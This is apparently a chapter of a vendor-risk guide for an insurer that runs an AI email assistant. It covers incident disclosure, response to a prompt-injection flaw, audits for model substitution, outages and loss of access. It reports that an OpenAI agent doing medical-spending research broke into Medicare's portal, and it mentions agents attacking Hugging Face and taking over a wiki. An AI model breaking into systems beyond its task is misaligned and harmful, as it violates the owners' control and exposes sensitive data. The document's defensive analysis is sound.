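Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), from the website Bot Mutiny, adds the date the agency first contacted OpenAI for details. The table uses Australian dates, and it was still June 18 in the United States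 when the break-in happened.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 | Information Age |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 | Information Age |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems | 83 | Information Age |
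| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 | Information Age |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 | Information Age |
| September 22 | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 95 | Bot Mutiny |

OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that it reached patients' records, personal information or passwords, so the direct harm seems to have been small.

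The delay could have done much more harm. The agency's staff confirmed that the weakness was still there on September 15, so other attackers could presumably have used it all summer. OpenAI had known about the break-in for at least 29 days when it sent the email. If it had been required to give notice within 48 hours of discovery, the agency would have heard by about August 14. That requirement would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, because OpenAI found the break-in only when it reviewed billions of earlier test and training runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

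Late notice also leaves customers less time to retrieve evidence before it is deleted. An organisation that keeps its logs for 90 days would have lost its records of June 19 on September 17, a week after OpenAI's email and five days before Services Australia asked for details. An organisation that keeps them for 30 days would have lost those records in July, before OpenAI had documented the incident.

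The government lost time too. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m., and nobody looked at it for almost 36 hours. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email arrived. A customer can prevent much of this delay by giving every vendor an address that someone watches at night, and by occasionally sending it a harmless test message.

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The need to investigate is a fair reason to delay the full account, but a two-line warning in August would have let the agency close the hole and save its logs while OpenAI completed its report. OpenAI later apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack,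 creates task force* (2026). It also told an inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

Another disclosure also came late. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki until Reuters published a story about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

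The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the government's response in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate but the company's later cooperation constructive. It also finds that the government's own procedures weren't designed for this kind of incident, and recommends considering mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines. On November 10, Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a duty for AI companies to report hacks, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026).

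### The first days after a notice

Suppose the insurer's product vendor writes late on a Friday that a flaw, now fixed, had let hidden instructions copy stored messages to outside servers. The exposure began before the insurer removed the assistant's search tool, so the assistant's current limits don't rule out earlier copying. The insurer should contain the problem, replace credentials, preserve records, question the vendor and then decide on legal notices. Some of this work can overlap, but the insurer should start by turning off the automatic deletion of logs. This takes a few minutes, and any log that expires over the weekend may be impossible to replace.

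To contain the problem, the insurer should block access in its own systems, where it doesn't have to wait for the vendor. The mail server can refuse the assistant's token, and the gateway can stop sending requests. Shutting down the whole assistant may let through some malicious emails that it catches but the ordinary mail filter misses. If the notice clearly limits the flaw to searches, the insurer could keep the narrow version that only returns a label. If the notice is vague, it is safer to stop everything until the vendor has answered some questions.

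The insurer replaces credentials after containment, since a new token could leak through the same flaw if it were still open. It should start with the search token, then replace the key for opening tickets. Before cancelling each one, staff should save the record of its permissions and recent use. The insurer must also search the stored messages for passwords and keys, because a thief may have read them. Cursor's losses spread this way. The insurer should act quickly, since thieves in the cases Read and McCarthy traced were testing stolen keys within 30 minutes.

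Preserving records means copying the gateway's log, the mail server's log, the vendor's audit log and the insurer's own settings to a place where few people can change them. Staff should save suspicious emails in their original form, with attachments, because forwarding them can alter the hidden parts. A hash of each file and a note of who copied it will help if the evidence reaches a court.

The insurer should also ask the vendor in writing to preserve its records and to pass the request on to the router and the inference provider. It shouldn't ask any of them to delete its data yet. Notion asked for deletion too early and then had to get the affected dataset from Fireworks. If the vendor keeps its promise of zero retention, it may have no text to preserve, so the insurer's own copies matter more.

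The insurer then sends the vendor specific questions:

1. On what date did the flaw first exist, as opposed to when someone reported it?
2. Which products, versions and settings did it affect, and did the insurer use them?
3. Which of the insurer's requests did the vendor examine for signs of an attack?
4. How far back do the vendor's logs go, and what would they have failed to record?
5. What should the insurer look for in its own logs?
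6. Who tested the repair, and did they try variations of the attack?
7. Did the router, the inference provider or any other company hold affected data?

The fourth answer is especially important if the vendor writes that it has "no evidence of exploitation", because a vendor that hadn't searched at all could truthfully write the same. Suppose the flaw existed for 120 days and the vendor searched complete logs for the last 30. It has ruled out attacks in those 30 days that its logs would reveal, but it knows nothing about the other 90.

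The insurer may have to meet legal deadlines before it has every answer. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The company can send a first notice with what it knows and add details later. An EU insurer may also have to report a major technology incident to its financial supervisor, normally within a day. In Australia, the law firm Sparke Helmore advises that the Privacy Act requires a reasonable and quick assessment of a suspected breach. In a statement on an earlier breach, the country's privacy regulator describes the duty of organisations under the Act to notify the people affected (OAIC, 2024).

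Sparke Helmore also warns that people who sue over such a breach may be unable to get evidence of what the AI company did. A customer deciding whom to notify has the same difficulty, but its own records can make the decision much easier. The insurer may have to treat all 40,000 messages as exposed, and write to everyone named in them, if it can't tell which ones the assistant opened. But if the mail server's log shows that one suspicious email led to five searches, each returning ten messages, the insurer can write only to the people named in those 50.

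## Preparing for changed models, outages and lost access

Good records help the insurer after an attack. Even without an attack, the vendor may change the model, the service may go down, or the insurer may lose access altogether.

### How a service changes under the same name

A hosted service has several parts that can change while its name, address and price stay the same.

| Change | How it happens | What the insurer might notice |
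|---|---|---|
| New model behind the same name | The vendor points a general name at a newer version | Different labels for the same email |
| Altered filters or hidden instructions | The vendor adjusts a threshold or rewrites its system prompt | More refusals, or success for attacks that used to fail |
| Different inference provider | A router or product vendor moves to another supplier | A change in speed or style |
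| Serving fault | A bug appears in the software that runs the model | Bad answers that come and go |

Anthropic has published accounts of two long episodes. In one, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began complaining in early August, but the company found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

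The second episode, in spring 2026, came from the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, so users reported very different symptoms. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of one change, which cleared Claude's older reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by April 20.

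Fortune (2026) reports that security professionals had warned of dangerously degraded code. LeadDev argues that developers need to be alerted during an incident, rather than given a detailed explanation several weeks later. Anthropic denies ever intentionally degrading its models, and the published evidence is consistent with that, but customers can't tell from a model's answers whether a bug or a deliberate cost-saving change made them worse.

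The 2026 episode did not affect the bare API, so a customer that tested only the API would have missed the problem in Claude Code.

### Detecting a change from outside

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for whether a provider serves the model it advertises. The auditor collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the provider, and the same number from a trusted copy of the model. The test then estimates the distance between the two sets:

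D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

a and a′ are answers from the trusted copy, b and b′ are answers from the provider, E is the average, and k is the number of positions where two answers to the same prompt match. D is large when answers resemble others from the same source more than they resemble answers from the other source.

In simulations, the test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real change, of 77.4%. The changes included fine-tuning and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. In summer 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them differed from the versions Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while Together's passed them all. Liang co-founded Together, which the paper discloses as a conflict of interest. A failed test shows that the answers differ,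 but doesn't establish that they are worse or that the provider is dishonest.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. One seller's GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own service. According to the paper, passing doesn't certify a seller, because the test covers only the answers sampled. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites research showing that providers can evade audits by substituting a model at random or by treating benchmark questions differently.

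*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to detect a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. This is difficult because honest providers also use different settings, which alter every answer. The auditor runs the advertised model and measures how unlikely that model would be to write each returned answer. The auditor then finds the temperature, a setting for randomness, that best fits the whole batch. This cancels most of the differences that affect all answers alike. If too many answers are still very unlikely, the auditor flags the provider.

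When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. The two older tests, adapted and calibrated for the same range of honest settings, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the comparison. But even with 400 requests, *API-TAIL* completely missed one substitute, which was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. This case closely resembles a provider quietly keeping an old version running.

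The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so customers can't use it on Claude or GPT-6. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many other methods need access to a model's internals or an honest report from the provider.

For a closed model, the insurer can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues also propose. The insurer's narrow assistant returns only one of four labels, so there is little text to compare. The insurer could keep 1,000 old emails and count how many labels change when it runs them again. It should first run the set twice in the same week to learn how much the labels vary on their own.

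### Testing whether attacks succeed more often

A changed label may be harmless, so the insurer should also repeat the attacks from its initial security testing. If the attacks succeed in 10 of 500 trials before a change and 20 of 500 after it, the success rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, but chance could still explain the difference.

The combined rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. If the true rate were 3% both times, the standard error of the difference would be

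√(0.03 × 0.97 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 1.08 percentage points.

The observed difference of two percentage points is 1.85 standard errors. A difference this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The insurer can't conclude that the model is as safe as before, because a test of this size would miss a true doubling from 2% to 4% more than half the time.

Smaller regressions need many more trials. This table gives the number required for an 80% chance of detection.

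| True change in success rate | Trials needed before and again after | Vendor charge for each round |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 6% | 380 | $25 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | $75 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,830 | $252 |

The insurer has to run the first round before the change, because it can't test the old model once the vendor has replaced it.

The insurer should again look at each hidden text separately. If one text accounts for all ten extra successes, going from none in ten trials to ten in ten, it has almost certainly become more effective, even though the overall difference does not meet the threshold.

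An insurer that runs the test every month at the 5% threshold also has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year. A sensible response to an alarm is a larger test, unless one text now works repeatedly.

### When the service is down

Availability of 99.5% allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. Anthropic (2026) listed the Claude API's availability over the previous 90 days as 99.17% on June 10, equivalent to about 18 hours of complete downtime. Its figure on August 26 was 99.46%, equivalent to about 12 hours.

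The insurer's service depends on several companies at once. If the product vendor and the inference provider are each available 99.5% of the time and the router 99.9%, and their failures are independent, all three are working 98.9% of the time. The service is then down for almost eight hours a month.

The incidents below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Anthropic (2026), IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) and IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). Most involved high error rates, so some requests still succeeded.

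| Date in 2026 | Service | Duration | Published cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3 | ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | Up to about 3.5 hours for some Grok services | A routing error at OpenAI, an infrastructure fault at Anthropic and an outage at SpaceXAI's Memphis computing centre |
| November 12–13 | Claude's connector for Microsoft 365 | 24 hours 37 minutes | A fault at Microsoft |
| November 23 | Claude API and apps | 1 hour 18 minutes | Not stated |
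| November 25 | ChatGPT | 4 hours 24 minutes | Not stated |

The Microsoft fault shows that an available model isn't enough. An insurer whose assistant read mail through that connector would have received more than 10,000 emails before the connector recovered.

Long outages also leave a backlog. After an outage of 4 hours and 24 minutes, about 1,830 emails would be waiting. An assistant that can work at twice the normal rate would clear the backlog in another 4.4 hours, but one with only 10% spare capacity would need 44 hours.

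A second vendor could cover most outages if the two failed independently. With 99.5% availability each, both would be down at the same time for about one minute a month. But if both use the same cloud, and that cloud is down 0.1% of the time, they will be down together for at least 43 minutes a month. If the cloud causes all of their outages, the second vendor won't reduce downtime.

Customers may not know what infrastructure two vendors share. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to fail at once, as they did on September 3. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "compute partners". Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, had reported in June that Anthropic was renting a data centre from SpaceX, so a customer that chose Grok as a fallback for Claude might have been relying on SpaceX for both. Nobody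 has confirmed that the September outages had a common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether they were a coincidence or the services shared a hidden dependency.

### How a customer loses access

An outage normally ends without any action by the customer, but lost access may be permanent. The mildest form of lost access is a model's retirement, because vendors usually announce it. If the contract gives the insurer 60 days' notice, the insurer can run the old and new models side by side and repeat its tests. Vendors can also retire a whole service. Anyscale, one of the nine companies that Gao and colleagues tested, closed its pay-per-use endpoints in August 2024.

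A vendor can suspend a customer's access without warning. On October 7, 2026, Anthropic reported that it had mistakenly paused some organisations for reaching their spending limits and refused their requests, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026). A status page showing a working service wouldn't have helped these customers. The insurer needs a telephone contact at the vendor and an alarm that counts refused requests as failures.

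Safety restrictions can remove part of a service. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to enable suitable use. The insurer might have a similar problem with malicious emails, and it has much less influence than a federal agency. It should find out whether the vendor has an approval process for defensive security work before it needs one.

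### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Government action can end access for reasons unrelated to the customer. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

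On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk or might force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws on March 3, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

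Civilian agencies lost access quickly. The General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management cut it off on February 27. On March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which is much easier to do before a shutdown.

The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He described AI models as highly vulnerable to manipulation and warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of possible hidden biases, backdoors and gradual "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. Michael argued that Anthropic's restrictions went beyond the law and that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said this referred to Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions if the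 Pentagon called in real time.

Anthropic replied that it only delivers the model. Once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed a copy, Anthropic can't access it, change it, shut it down or see the prompts. Anthropic said the copy stays the same until a new version completely replaces it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before use. The government submitted no evidence against this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models.

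On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied the company due process. It also found the designation under Section 3252, a law on national security systems, unlawful and arbitrary. The court noted that on March 4, a day after the designation, Michael had told Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own vendors.

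In April, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refusing to suspend it while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

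Those two judges formed the majority that upheld the designation on September 25, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider continued integration of Claude a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without evidence of hostility, and that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case.

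Anthropic has strong evidence against the claim that it could interfere with an installed copy of its model. Its evidence is weaker against the worry that the next version could have hidden behaviour, because tests can't rule out everything a model might do. But that worry applies to every developer, so it isn't a reason to exclude only Anthropic.

Ordinary customers are much more exposed to their vendor. The insurer has no copy of the model, and the companies behind its assistant can change the model, adjust the filters or suspend the account. Vendors of hosted services normally have the kind of influence that the Pentagon feared.

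A designation can also affect companies outside government. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told the California court that the Section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other work. That is much narrower than what Hegseth originally announced. A customer with defence contracts would need to know quickly which products contain the vendor's model and which contracts those products serve.

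### Four fallbacks

The insurer can prepare for all of these losses with some combination of manual work, older tools, a second vendor and an open model on its own computers.

| Fallback | Gain | Cost | Security work for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual checks | No dependence on any model | About 500 hours a day for all 10,000 emails | Training clerks and choosing which emails to check |
| Older tools | Already running, cheap and unaffected by hidden instructions | They miss attacks that depend on the meaning of a message | Updating rules and reviewing quarantined mail |
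| Second vendor | Similar abilities within minutes | Another contract, and another chain of companies that sees the text | Repeating every security test and keeping two sets of settings |
| Open model in-house | Nobody else can change or withdraw it | Hardware, specialists and possibly worse detection | Almost everything the vendor did |

Clerks could check every email only if the outage were very short. At three minutes per email, even four hours of mail would take 83 hours to check. They could instead check only messages from new senders that contain a link or attachment, while the mail server holds the rest or the ordinary filter handles them.

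A second vendor is the easiest way to keep the assistant's abilities, but the insurer has to know that the backup works. It could send 5% of its email to the second vendor every day, which would cost about $12,000 a year at the current price. This would reveal expired keys and changed formats before an emergency, but it would also give the second vendor 500 emails a day to protect. The two models may share weaknesses, so a backup for outages may not help against an attack.

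An open model gives the insurer a stable copy, like the one the Pentagon had. The insurer could choose when to replace it, see the exact tokens and keep every log. But it would also have to encode role tags correctly, build the injection filters, repair flaws in the software that runs the model and avoid mistakes like the missing password at NEAR AI. No vendor would warn it about attacks on other customers.

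If running the $6,950 machine on Dragos's list takes half the time of an engineer who costs $150,000 a year, the labour costs $75,000 a year, more than ten times the price of the machine. For the insurer, a second vendor plus the ordinary filter is probably the better choice. An organisation that can't send its text outside, or that must keep working if a government bars its vendors, has a stronger reason to run its own model.

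### A switch-over exercise for the insurer

Suppose the insurer has a second vendor on standby for the narrow version of its assistant. It can test the arrangement by blocking its gateway's connection to the main vendor for four hours on a working day. Staff know there will be an exercise that month but not when. A coordinator can restore the connection at any time.

1. The coordinator blocks the connection, and the mail server holds new email.
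2. The person on duty identifies the failure, starts the second vendor's service and releases the held email to it.
3. Testers add 100 invented malicious emails, 1,000 harmless ones from the archive and the saved hidden-instruction attacks, all addressed to test mailboxes.
4. The coordinator restores the connection, and staff return to the main vendor.
5. Staff compare the mail server's records with those of both vendors.

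The invented emails are necessary because too few real malicious ones arrive in four hours to measure detection.

| Measurement | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Alarm reaches the person on duty | Within 5 minutes |
| Second vendor starts checking email | Within 30 minutes, without help from whoever built the system |
| Email delivered without a check | None |
| Longest delay for a harmless email | One hour |
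| Invented malicious emails caught | At least 90 of 100 |
| Harmless test emails flagged | At most 20 of 1,000 |
| Hidden instructions | No text works more than once in ten attempts |
| Attempt to search stored messages from the second vendor's account | The mail server refuses and records it |
| Records after the return | Every email appears once, as delivered, quarantined or still held |

The detection limit allows for chance variation. A service that truly catches 95% of such emails would fail about 1% of the time, and one that catches 85% would pass about 10% of the time.

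A four-hour exercise can't show whether the insurer could manage without its main vendor permanently. Once a year, it should run a full day's 10,000 emails through the second vendor, which may reveal usage limits that a shorter exercise would miss. On the same day, staff should list every product that contains the main vendor's model, as the federal agencies had to do in March. If both vendors use the same cloud, the insurer should repeat the four-hour exercise with both connections blocked, leaving only the ordinary filter and the clerks.
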